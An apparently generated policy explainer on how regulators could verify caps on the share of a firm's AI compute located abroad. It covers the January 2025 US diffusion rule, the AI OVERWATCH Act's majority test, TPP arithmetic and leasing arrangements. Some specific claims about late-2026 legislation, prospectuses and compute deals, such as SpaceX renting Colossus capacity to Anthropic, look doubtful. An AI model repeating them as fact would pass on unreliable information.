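# Verifying the share of a firm's compute located in particular jurisdictions

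## Rules that limit where a firm's computing capacity may be

A share cap limits the percentage of a company's AI computing capacity that it may place in a particular country or group of countries. The United States adopted the first detailed share caps in January 2025 as part of its export controls, which govern what goods and technology may leave the country and who may receive them. It never enforced the caps. Members of Congress have since introduced bills to bring back a simpler version, which would bar certain American firms from placing most of their capacity abroad.

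To check a rule like this, a regulator has to determine what fraction of a firm's computing capacity is in the restricted places. Part of this is bookkeeping, but the hard part comes from how the industry owns, rents and moves its machines.

### Chips, data centres and tenants

Most large AI systems run on specialised processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit the huge volume of simple, parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia sells most GPUs, while Google and Amazon design their own chips for the same work. The data-centre versions of these processors, commonly called AI chips, can cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and the export rules target them. People in the field call the capacity of these chips "compute".

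A data centre is a building that supplies chips with power, cooling and fast network connections. Training a leading model means setting its internal parameters by running enormous amounts of data through it. This can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and it works best when the chips are close together. Inference, which means answering users' requests after training, is much easier to split between sites. Companies have commercial reasons to do it near their customers, so a firm with many users in India or Brazil will usually want some chips there.

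The firm that owns a chip is often not the firm that uses it. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure buy chips in bulk and rent them out by the hour or by the year. Their customers, called tenants, may share a building, a server or even a chip. A tenant typically picks a "region", a named group of data centres in one area, and never sees the machine. An AI developer can therefore use vast amounts of compute while owning very little of it. For example, a developer in California might rent chips from a cloud company that leases them from a finance company, with the chips housed in Norway in a building owned by a Norwegian property firm. Any of these four companies could arguably count as the one with compute in Norway, so a cap on the share of a firm's compute in a given country has to specify which company the chips count towards.

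A rule that limits the share of a firm's computing capacity in a jurisdiction needs a way to add up chips that differ in power, since counting an old chip and a new one as equals would make the percentage nearly meaningless. US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. TPP measures a chip's maximum performance, so an idle chip counts as much as a busy one.

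### Why a government might cap a percentage

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025. BIS argued in the rule that sending advanced AI models, or the means to produce them, to any foreign destination raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country. It still wanted a good deal of compute to go overseas, because it expected foreign users to find valuable applications that American firms would miss and thought American developers might need large clusters of chips abroad to stay ahead. It wanted the biggest clusters to stay in places where it judged the risk low.

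BIS made that argument about location in general. In the same document, it noted that leading developers were increasing their scale "by several multiples each year", and the case for writing the limit as a percentage follows fairly directly from that growth. Suppose a firm's capacity triples annually, and a regulator gives it a fixed foreign allowance equal to a quarter of what it owns today. After three years the firm owns 27 times as much, and the allowance is less than 1% of the total. The regulator would have to keep renegotiating a fixed allowance, but not a 25% cap, because the capacity allowed under the cap grows with the firm's total.

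A percentage cap also gives firms a reason to build in the places the rule favours. Under a 50% cap on foreign capacity, a firm at its limit has to add one unit at home for every unit it adds abroad. Under a 7% cap for a single country, it has to add about 13 units elsewhere for each one it adds there.

One drawback of capping the share of a firm's chips in a country is that the cap doesn't limit their number. Under a 7% cap, a company that owns a million AI chips may put 70,000 of them in one country, while a company that owns 10,000 may put only 700 there. If the worry is that a government or a thief might get hold of a cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, the 70,000 chips are the problem, and the cap permits them. A share cap is better suited to keeping most of a firm's computing capacity in one place than to keeping any given site small.

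A percentage limit is also harder to verify than a fixed one. To enforce a limit of 700 chips in a country, an inspector needs to know how many chips the firm has there. To enforce a limit of 7% of the firm's total, the inspector also needs to know how many it has at home, in states such as Virginia and Texas, and domestic deliveries leave no export paperwork. A firm near its limit can lower its reported percentage either by hiding chips abroad or by overstating how many it has at home.

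### The three caps of January 2025

The January 2025 rule, called the "AI Diffusion Rule" in most press coverage, required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. The valuable exception for a large cloud company was universal validated end user status. BIS would vet the company once, and the company could then install AI chips across most of the world without a licence for each delivery. Only firms headquartered in the United States or one of 18 close allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could apply. Companies from most other countries could seek a national version of the status, which depended on an arrangement between their government and the US government and had no share caps.

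A company with universal status had to meet a long list of conditions, which BIS published as Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of its regulations. They included a demanding federal security standard for cloud systems, vetting of everyone with unescorted access to the data centre, and proof that the company had removed Chinese suppliers of advanced chips and networking equipment. The server core areas could not have windows. The company had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under its authorisation, and it could not transfer any to China or to other countries under a US arms embargo without permission. It also had to report to BIS twice a year on the chips at each facility.

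Paragraph 6 of those terms contains three share caps. A company with universal status could not "transfer or install" more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the listed allies, or more than 7% in any single country outside that group. The third cap applied only to companies headquartered in the United States, which could not place more than 50% of their total outside the country. The total was the combined TPP of all chips above the rule's performance threshold owned by the company, its parents, and its subsidiaries.

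An invented American company with 1,000 million TPP shows how the caps fit together.

| Location | Capacity (million TPP) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 520 | 52% |
| Japan, Norway and the UK | 260 | 26% |
| Malaysia | 80 | 8% |
| United Arab Emirates | 60 | 6% |
| India | 50 | 5% |
| Brazil | 30 | 3% |

The company has 48% of its capacity outside the United States, which is within the 50% cap. It has 22% outside the allied group, which is within the 25% cap. But it has 8% in Malaysia, which breaches the 7% limit for one country. It could reduce that share to 7% by moving 10 million TPP out of Malaysia, around 625 chips of 16,000 TPP each. It could also keep its 80 million TPP there and add about 143 million TPP at home, which would raise its total to roughly 1,143 million TPP.

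Under the 7% cap, a company that wanted to use its full 25% had to build in at least four countries, because three at the maximum come to only 21%. It also needed permission from BIS to train the most advanced class of models outside the allied group. Without that permission, it could use the capacity under the 25% cap only for inference and less advanced training.

None of this was put into practice. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS did not require compliance until 15 May. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that in May, amid protests from industry and American allies, BIS announced under the new Trump administration that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The first chip accounts after the compliance date would have been due on 1 August, after BIS had abandoned the rule, so nobody ever checked a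 share that a company had reported under it.

The text then stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, and lawyers were unsure which parts of it still applied. BIS resolved most of this uncertainty with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and, according to Morrison Foerster, formally removed most of the January 2025 rule. So the most detailed share caps that a government has put into regulation left no enforcement record, such as audit findings, disputed counts or penalties, from which a later regulator could learn.

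### The majority test

Congress returned to the idea of a share cap in the AI OVERWATCH Act, the successor to the GAIN AI Act of 2025. The earlier bill would have put American buyers of AI chips ahead of buyers in China. Its supporters tried to attach it to that year's defence bill, but Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators took it out (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Most of the AI OVERWATCH Act concerns licences for chip sales to China and a few other countries. The share cap is in a subsection on "trusted United States persons".

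Under the U.S. House's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), a company with that designation could ship AI chips to its own foreign data centres without the licences that BIS otherwise requires. This exemption would not cover shipments to a "country of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, or Venezuela under Maduro), and the company or its subsidiaries would have to keep ownership and control of the chips once they were running. To earn the designation, the company would have to meet standards written by BIS. Under one of these, the majority test, the company "may not transfer or install a majority" of its total TPP outside the United States. Another limits ownership by entities based in countries of concern to 10%.

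The US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) keeps the majority test word for word. It narrows the exemption by excluding every country under a US arms embargo, and it adds a requirement that the company know who its customers are.

The majority test sets the same limit as the old 50% cap, since both let a firm have up to half its capacity outside America. The January 2025 caps also pushed compute towards allies and kept the share in any one other country small, which the majority test does not do. The invented company above, with 48% of its capacity abroad, would still pass if it moved all of that 48% to the Emirates.

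The condition is also voluntary. A company that does not want the designation can put its chips where it likes, provided it gets the licences it needs. How many firms would accept the condition depends on how much trouble the designation would save them, which changed with the November 2026 rule. Morrison Foerster report that the rule requires licences for AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying companies with US headquarters, subject to reporting. An American cloud provider would therefore gain little from the designation when building in Malaysia, but could gain a lot in Saudi Arabia or the Emirates, which fall in country groups where the licence requirement applies without that exemption.

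The bills' list of standards ends by requiring BIS to prescribe "annual audit or attestation requirements" to ensure compliance with the majority test and with the security and ownership standards. An audit means that an outsider examines the evidence, while an attestation is the firm's own signed statement that it complies. Because either would suffice, BIS could satisfy the statute by requiring only a signed statement each year. The bills do not specify when to measure the share, what an auditor would examine, or whether rented chips count. Both versions give BIS 90 days from enactment to settle these questions in regulations. That looks tight, because BIS must also consult the public in that time.

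### Where the bill stands

Representative Brian Mast introduced the House version on 18 December 2025, and Senator Jim Banks introduced the Senate version on 30 April 2026 with five co-sponsors from both parties, including Elizabeth Warren and Tom Cotton. Supporters then decided to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June Mast offered the Act as an amendment to that bill. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains both the majority test and the clause on audit or attestation. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July article that Senator Banks's office reproduced, reported that the Senate's package of amendments would also include the Act. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk,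 while the Senate's version stalled.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle to a joint text by agreeing to let the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other chip bills into the defence bill. One of the two, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to track where their chips are. A senior House Republican released the text, which is more than 4,000 pages long, on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, wrote that the House could vote on it that week. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg story, reports that the bill includes the AI OVERWATCH Act and that Congress is on track to pass the bill within days.

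As of 8 December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the package, which is the bill most likely to become law, includes the majority test. Shepardson and Freifeld describe new powers for Congress over advanced chip exports, an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and a duty on the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips. Faisal gives much the same account. Neither article mentions trusted firms or any limit on the share of capacity abroad. The duty on remote access is not in the House bill of December 2025 or the Senate bill of April 2026, so negotiators plainly reworked the Act before it went into the package, and they could have removed the majority test. The test appears in the two bills and the June amendment, but it is not yet law.

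### Fixed quantities and shipment ratios

US chip rules contain other numbers that look like share caps and call for quite different evidence.

Some limits are fixed quantities. The November 2026 rule, for instance, requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is equivalent to 750 chips of 16,000 TPP each. To check whether a data centre exceeds the limit, a regulator has to find out how much computing power those customers are getting, which is difficult, but does not need to know how much capacity the operator has elsewhere.

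Other rules limit the ratio between a seller's shipments to different countries. In January 2026 BIS made it possible to license sales of certain Nvidia-class chips, such as the H200, to China case by case. One condition is that the volume of a product a seller ships to China may not exceed 50% of the volume it ships to customers in the United States. If a chipmaker sells a million units of a product in the United States, it may sell up to 500,000 in China, so China receives at most a third of the combined sales to the two countries.

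The condition applies to the company that makes the chips and covers what it shipped over some period, and to whom. Invoices and shipping records can show that. A share cap applies to the company that runs the chips and covers everything it has installed around the world on a given day, including chips it bought years ago from several suppliers and has moved since. A chipmaker's sales ledger is useful evidence for checking a share cap, but it goes out of date as soon as a buyer resells a server, retires it or ships it to another country.

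## How the share is calculated

A share cap comes down to one division. The firm adds up the TPP of its covered chips in the capped country, or group of countries, and divides by the TPP of all its covered chips worldwide:

share = A / T

The share is A divided by T, where A is the firm's computing capacity in the capped jurisdiction and T is its worldwide capacity, including A. Both are calculated by multiplying the number of chips of each model by that model's total processing performance (TPP) and adding the results. For example, a firm with 2,000 chips of 15,832 TPP each and 1,000 chips of 4,992 TPP each in Brazil has about 36.7 million TPP there. If it has 600 million TPP worldwide, its share in Brazil is 6.1%.

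Exporters already do part of this calculation. The US export regulations, in the copy hosted by CustomsMobile, require anyone applying for a licence to ship AI hardware to state each item's aggregate total processing performance (TPP), which means adding up the TPP of the chips inside it.

### Calculating TPP

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced TPP to replace an earlier measure that multiplied a chip's bit length by its trillions of operations per second. A commenter had pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". BIS agreed that this was ambiguous and wrote a formula:

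TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what it does when it runs an AI model. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets conventionally count each step as two operations. The speed on a datasheet therefore usually includes the 2 already and only needs to be multiplied by the bit length, which is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs are added together.

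Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its successor, the H100, performs about 989.5 trillion, so its TPP is about 15,832. The table adds two later chips, and the memory speeds and power ratings that Nvidia publishes for the fastest version of each chip.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Rated power (watts) |
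|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 700 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 700 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8.0 | 1,000 |

People seem to have had the H100 in mind as the reference chip in January 2025. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, or about 15,800 TPP each.

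The technical notes to the regulation require the use of a chip's theoretical peak speed, which they treat as the highest figure the manufacturer claims. This must also be the "dense" speed. Many chips can skip some multiplications by zero, which is called sparsity, and Nvidia's headline figures often include this, which doubles them. Using sparse figures distorts the share if it inflates the total for one location more than another. For example, a firm with 80 million TPP in Malaysia and 920 million elsewhere has an 8% share in Malaysia. If it used sparse figures for everything outside Malaysia, it would report 80 million out of 1,920 million, or 4.2%.

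Product names can also cause errors. Nvidia sold a plug-in card version of the H100 with only about 12,100 TPP, so the TPP assigned to a chip listed only as "H100" could be off by almost a quarter. A regulator could avoid most of these errors by publishing one TPP figure for each exact model and requiring every firm to use it.

When a chip has different TPPs at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. The H100's TPP is the same at 8 and 16 bits, because halving the bit length doubles its speed. Nvidia's newer B300, in its fastest configuration, performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 40,000, but 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives 60,000. The B300 therefore counts as 60,000 even if its owner never runs anything at 4 bits.

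BIS has had to replace a performance measure for a similar reason before. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula had not kept up with computer architecture. It gave systems built from cheap, widely available microprocessors the same scores as special-order supercomputers that mattered far more to national security. TPP could become outdated in the same way if chip designs keep diverging. This would affect a share cap more than a simple threshold, because the distortion would enter every total instead of mattering only for chips near the threshold.

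### How much a firm may add

A firm planning a data centre wants to know how much capacity it can add in a capped country before it hits the limit. The obvious answer is the cap times the total, minus what it already has there, but this is slightly too low because the new chips also increase the total. If the firm adds x, it needs

(A + x) / (T + x) ≤ c

where c is the cap. Multiplying out gives A + x ≤ cT + cx, and collecting the terms in x gives the headroom:

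x ≤ (cT − A) / (1 − c)

If a firm has 1,000 million TPP in total and 60 million in a country with a 7% cap, its headroom for new chips there is (70 − 60) / 0.93, or about 10.75 million TPP, which is 679 H100s. If it instead moves in chips it already owns from another country, its total stays the same and the headroom is only 10 million TPP, or 631 H100s.

Under a cap of c, each unit of compute added elsewhere allows c / (1 − c) more units in the capped country. For a 7% cap, this gives the earlier figure of about 13 units elsewhere for each unit in the capped country.

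When several caps apply, the firm has to satisfy all of them, and the one with the lowest percentage may not be the tightest. The invented company in the previous section had 30 million TPP in Brazil out of 1,000 million in total. Leaving aside its breach in Malaysia, the 7% cap alone would allow it to add 43 million in Brazil. But it already has 220 million outside the allied group, where the cap is 25%, and 480 million outside the United States, where the cap is 50%. Each of these two caps limits the addition to 40 million.

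The share can also rise without any chip moving. Suppose the firm with 60 million of its 1,000 million TPP in the capped country retires 150 million TPP of old chips at home, about 30,000 A100s. Its share in the capped country rises from 6% to 60 / 850, or 7.06%. It could get back under the cap by moving 32 H100s out of the capped country or by installing about 452 at home.

Whether this firm has broken the rule depends on how the rule is read. Both the January 2025 caps and the majority test limit what a company may "transfer or install", and a firm that switches off servers in Virginia has not transferred or installed anything abroad. On a literal reading, the firm is over 7% but has not broken the rule, at least until it next installs a chip in that country. On the other reading, the caps limit how much compute the firm may have in each country, whatever caused its share there to rise.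 The second reading fits the rule's purpose better, but a firm facing a penalty would argue for the first. The drafters could have avoided the problem by writing "have installed", perhaps with a grace period for firms that exceed the limit because they retired servers at home.

### Other ways to measure capacity

TPP began as a way to decide whether a single chip was powerful enough to be subject to export controls. In the 2023 rule, BIS contrasted it with an older formula that rates the combined performance of many chips in one computer. The January 2025 rule then added up TPP across whole fleets, and Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 rule adds it up across data centres that share work over a network. Other ways of measuring a fleet can give different results.

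A hypothetical American firm subject to the majority test has 10,000 B200s at home and 20,000 H200s abroad. Over a 30-day month, its home chips are in use 90% of the time, mostly for training, and its foreign chips are in use 40% of the time, to serve users' requests.

| Measure | United States | Abroad | Share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 20,000 | 66.7% |
| Rated power of the chips | 10 megawatts | 14 megawatts | 58.3% |
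| Memory bandwidth | 80,000 terabytes per second | 96,000 terabytes per second | 54.5% |
| Chip-hours used | 6.48 million | 5.76 million | 47.1% |
| TPP | 360 million | 316.6 million | 46.8% |

The firm passes on TPP and on chip-hours used, but fails on the other three measures. Most firms install their newest chips in some places sooner than in others, so the measures should disagree fairly often when a firm's share is near a limit.

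Counting chips is the simplest method and the easiest to check by walking through a building, but it treats an A100 as equal to a B200, which has seven times the TPP. Someone outside the company can estimate power use in megawatts, but this measure gives too much weight to old hardware, because an A100 draws almost three times as much power per unit of TPP as a B200. A data centre's power use also includes cooling and networking, which vary with the climate and building design.

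Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read and write its own memory, is the most serious alternative to TPP because it often limits inference more than arithmetic does. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 43% more bandwidth, which makes it considerably better for many inference jobs. In January 2025, BIS told exporters using one licence exception that reviewers would look at whether a chip exceeded 2,800 TPP or 1,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. *119 HR 6996*, a U.S. House bill about exporting American AI technology, lists among its aims keeping a majority of the world's AI computing capacity "and memory bandwidth" in the United States. That aim concerns the world's capacity rather than any one firm's, but a drafter could turn it into a second test for each company, which the firm in the table would fail.

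A share calculated from chip-hours used reflects what the firm did with its hardware. But if the concern is seizure of a cluster or theft from it, idle chips matter as much as busy ones, and a firm could lower its foreign share just by leaving foreign chips idle. Usage also changes every hour and is hard to check from outside. For a rule about where training capacity is located, total processing performance (TPP) seems to me a suitable measure except in marginal cases, because it is public, stays fixed for the life of the chip, and gives the newest hardware roughly the right weight. For a rule about inference, I expect bandwidth to work better.

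### Which chips count towards the total

Under any of these measures, a rule must specify which chips to include. The January 2025 caps counted a chip if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its "performance density" was at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern transistor designs. The second condition covered small but efficient chips, which a buyer could otherwise combine to replace a large one. The definition also covered chips other than GPUs, including Google's and Amazon's own designs, if they met the thresholds.

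Chips below the threshold count as zero. Nvidia's V100, the leading AI chip of 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 and a large die, so 100,000 of them could add nothing to a firm's total. The A100 exceeds the threshold by only 4%.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would set a lower threshold. According to the bill-summary site PolicyRisk, the Senate version covers chips with a TPP of 4,800, a TPP of 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2, and it adds criteria for memory and interconnect bandwidth. The text before the U.S. Congress also covers products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to controlled ones, so the total is open to some dispute.

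Leaving out weaker chips can raise or lower a firm's share, depending on where the firm keeps them. Suppose a firm has 68 million TPP of top-end chips in a country with a 7% cap, 882 million TPP of them elsewhere, and 50 million TPP of mid-range chips in its home country. Its share in the capped country is 6.8% if the mid-range chips are counted and 7.2% if they are not.

A rule that covers chips under the bandwidth criteria but counts their TPP could understate their capacity for inference. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has about 2,370 TPP but 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, more than an H100. Such a rule would count an H20 as 15% of an H100, although it may do much of an H100's work in inference.

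Chips sold for gaming are another borderline case. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, has a TPP of about 5,285. The January 2025 caps appear to have included it, because they exempted products not marketed for data centres only below 4,800 TPP. The draft *AI Overwatch Act* in the U.S. Congress excludes ordinary central processors and any chip that is "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", whatever its speed. A cloud company that rents out these gaming cards would therefore have counted them under the January 2025 caps but would not count them under the draft act.

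### Chips in crates and broken chips

A large firm always has some chips on order, some in transit and some in a warehouse waiting for power. Suppose a firm has 1,000 million TPP running, including 60 million in a country where it may hold at most 7% of its compute. It also has uninstalled chips totaling 15 million TPP in that country and 100 million at home. The country's share is 6% if only installed chips count, 7.4% (75 / 1,015) if the uninstalled chips there are added, and 6.7% (75 / 1,115) if all uninstalled chips are added.

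The January 2025 text points towards counting all of a company's chips, whether or not they are installed. The total included every chip the company owned, running or not, and the caps applied to chips it transferred as well as ones it installed. In the twice-yearly report, BIS asked for aggregate compute "including chips transferred but not yet installed". Counting uninstalled chips prevents a firm from hiding a year's supply by shipping it abroad and leaving it in boxes until after the count. It also lets a firm dilute its foreign share by stockpiling chips at home. Stockpiling is an expensive way to comply because chips lose value quickly, but a firm that has already bought more chips than it can power would lower its foreign share at no extra cost.

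Broken chips raise the same difficulty. The report had to include chips that the firm had lost, damaged, moved or resold, and chips that had failed. BIS said that such chips would no longer count toward two of the rule's fixed quotas, those on countries and on companies with the national version of validated status, but it did not say so for the share caps. A firm near its limit therefore has an incentive to write off faulty chips abroad immediately and to keep counting faulty chips at home for as long as possible. A rule can remove most of this incentive by applying the same test in every country. For example, a chip could leave the count once it has been out of service for 90 days and the firm can document what became of it.

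### Fixed dates or averages

A firm's share changes whenever it installs or retires a chip, so the rule must also specify when to measure it. Paragraph 6 of the January 2025 terms does this explicitly only for the 50% cap for American companies. That cap is in the paragraph's last sentence, which ends "as measured on the reporting dates outlined in Section 10". Those dates were 1 February and 1 August. The 25% and 7% caps are in the sentence before it, which gives no measurement dates.

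I think the 50% cap applied only on the two dates and the 25% and 7% caps applied every day, though BIS never had occasion to say whether it meant this. The dates appear in a separate sentence that applies only to American firms, and both the introduction to the rule and Perkins Coie's summary set out all three caps without mentioning dates. The terms also obliged a company to notify BIS if "at any time" it failed to meet any requirement, which would be a strange duty if every cap applied only twice a year. One can still argue that the dates apply to all three caps, because the caps use the same total, the firm would calculate them from the same twice-yearly report, and it is hard to see why anyone would check one on two days a year and the others continuously.

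The phrase is imprecise even for the 50% cap. The reports were due on 1 February and 1 August, but a company that files a complete global count on 1 February must have counted earlier, and the terms give no cut-off date.

If a firm knows the measurement dates in advance, it can time its installations around them. Suppose an American firm has 490 million of its 1,000 million TPP abroad on 1 February, a share of 49%. The next day it switches on another 200 million abroad, raising its share to 690 / 1,200, or 57.5%. On 31 July it installs 180 million at home, which lowers the share to 690 / 1,380, or exactly 50%, for the August count. The firm complies on both dates but is well over the limit for almost all of the six months between them.

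The firm can do this by timing deliveries, delaying the retirement of servers at home, or selling a foreign site in January and buying it back in February. These methods are much easier than moving thousands of servers for one day, which would be slow and risky. The rule also required 60 days' notice of many such moves.

Averaging over the period would put the firm in this example over the limit, at about 57.5%. But there are two ways to take an average, and they can give different results. Suppose a firm has 275 million TPP abroad out of 500 million for three months, then 690 million out of 1,500 million for the next three. Its shares are 55% and 46%, which average 50.5%. Adding up the capacity for both periods before dividing gives 965 / 2,000, or 48.3%. The second method gives more weight to the period when the firm was bigger. I think it suits a rule about where most of the capacity is,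 but it favours any firm that was over the limit while it was small.

Averaging the share over time lets a firm offset three months at 60% with three months at 40%, which may not satisfy a government that worries about what a thief could reach on a particular day. It also requires the firm to keep a dated record of every installation, removal and transfer, whereas measuring the share on a fixed date requires only one accurate count.

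With the same records, a regulator could instead pick a few days at random after the period has ended and ask for the share on each. By checking four random days, the regulator would have about a 34% chance of catching a firm that was over the limit for a tenth of the year, and about a 94% chance if the firm was over for half the year. The firm couldn't prepare for those days in advance, though it could still falsify the records afterwards.

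## Whose chips count: ownership, leases and corporate groups

All of these calculations start from a list of the firm's chips, and a firm and its regulator can disagree about what belongs on it. Suppose an AI developer owns 100 chips in the United States and rents 100 identical chips in Norway. The share of its compute abroad is 0% if the list contains the chips it owns, and 50% if the list contains the chips it uses. Under a 50% cap, the developer would have to add a chip at home before renting another in Norway if the regulator counted chips by use, but it could rent any number there if the regulator counted them by ownership.

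A rule can assign a chip to the company that owns it, the company that controls it, or the company whose work runs on it. The choice makes no difference for a firm that buys its own servers and runs them in its own building, but some leading AI developers now work very differently.

### The wording of the US rules

The January 2025 rule counts chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities", which includes chips that a firm rents out but not chips that it rents from others, however long the lease. Under the guidance in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the company that owned the chips had to apply for validated status and might have to name the other companies involved in the data centre. If a different company operated the chips, both companies had to hold an authorisation.

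Counting the chips of a firm's parent and subsidiaries stops the firm from hiding foreign chips in those companies, but it may miss chips held by sister companies. Suppose a holding company with no chips of its own has one subsidiary with 400 million TPP in the United States and another with 300 million in India. If the American subsidiary applies for universal status, a literal count of its own chips, its parent's and its subsidiaries' gives 0% abroad. Adding the sister company gives 42.9%, all in one country with a 7% limit. Elsewhere in the same rule, BIS did include sister companies, in an exception for chip manufacturing that defines a firm as including "other subsidiaries of the same parent". The American subsidiary could argue that BIS deliberately left those words out of the caps, and BIS could answer that whatever a parent's subsidiaries own belongs to the parent.

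The AI OVERWATCH Act uses different wording for its exemption and its majority test. The exemption requires "ownership and control", as do the U.S. House amendment of June 2026 and, according to PolicyRisk, the Senate bill. A trusted cloud company could still rent an exempted chip to customers because it would keep ownership, although a customer that has a whole building and its own administrators might have much of the control. The company could not sell the chip to a finance company and lease it back.

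The majority test does not mention ownership or control. The "its" in "its aggregate total processing performance" could mean the chips the firm owns or all the chips it can use. Because the exemption mentions subsidiaries and the majority test does not, a firm might claim that chips belonging to a foreign subsidiary are not "its" chips. If that reading held, any firm could pass the test by moving its foreign chips into a subsidiary. Congress can hardly intend that result, but BIS would need to close the gap in its regulations.

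If "its" means ownership, the exempted chips and the counted chips are at least the same kind of chips. But a trusted firm could then keep every chip it owns in Virginia, rent ten times as many from a cloud company in the Gulf, and report that 0% of its chips are abroad.

### Chips that count twice or not at all

Counting each chip for both its owner and its user closes the gap for rented foreign chips but creates a new one for rented chips at home.

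Suppose company X owns 100 chips at home and 100 abroad. It rents all its home chips to company Y, which owns another 100 abroad. X reports that 100 of its 200 chips are abroad, and Y reports the same because it counts the chips it rents from X. Both firms report 50% abroad, but 200 of the 300 chips are abroad. Because both firms count the same home chips, each home chip offsets two foreign ones. A regulator who adds the two reports also gets a total of 400 chips, which can't be reliably compared with chipmakers' sales.

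If the rule lets owners exclude some chips, those chips may not be counted in any firm's total. Cloud companies might reasonably ask to exclude chips on multi-year leases to a single customer, since the customer decides how to use them. But if the customer has to report only chips it owns, nobody reports the leased ones. X could lease its 100 foreign chips this way and cut its foreign share from 50% to zero without moving any of them.

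Chips can also go uncounted without any exclusion if their owner is outside the rule. A finance company that never applies for trusted status can own any number of chips abroad, and under an ownership count they appear in no firm's share.

### Developers that rent most of their compute

An AI company may own little of the compute it uses, as Anthropic's finances show. On 26 October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies submit before selling shares to the public. According to Global Data Center Hub's (2026) reading of the filing in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by the end of June, had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Even if the whole $482 million had gone on chips at $30,000 each,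 it would have bought only about 16,000. The technology analyst Nick Patience put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $895 billion by November and noted that the large cloud companies own most of the capacity.

Counting only owned chips can give a misleading share for a company that leases most or all of its compute. If a developer owns no covered chips, its share is zero divided by zero. If it owns a few, their location may not reflect where the rest of its compute is. A developer that owns 5 million TPP in the United States and 10 million abroad, and leases another 900 million in the United States, has 66.7% of its compute abroad by ownership but 1.1% by use. It would fail the majority test even though almost all the compute it uses is in the United States.

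A count by use is also problematic because the total depends on other companies' decisions. According to the SpaceX prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX trains its Grok 5 model at Colossus II and rents capacity across both Colossus clusters to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, count two such agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and calculate that notice on the earlier one could be given from January 2027.

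Suppose a developer uses 520 million TPP at home and 480 million abroad, and 100 million of its home capacity is on terms like these. If the supplier takes that capacity back, the developer's share abroad rises from 48% to 53.3%. A rule that counts chips by who uses them would therefore need a grace period, as for servers retired at home.

### Financing vehicles and split sites

A financing vehicle is a company set up to own particular assets and borrow against them. It borrows to buy chips and leases them to an AI company, whose payments service the debt. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were selling to lenders. The vehicle would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for data centres reportedly in New York, Texas and Louisiana, among other places. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic,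 Adding It Up*, put the debt of such a vehicle at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom, Google's partner in making the chips, guarantees $29 billion. Forkast puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt in such vehicles at $71 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom also helps with the rent, through notes that cover Anthropic's chip payments.

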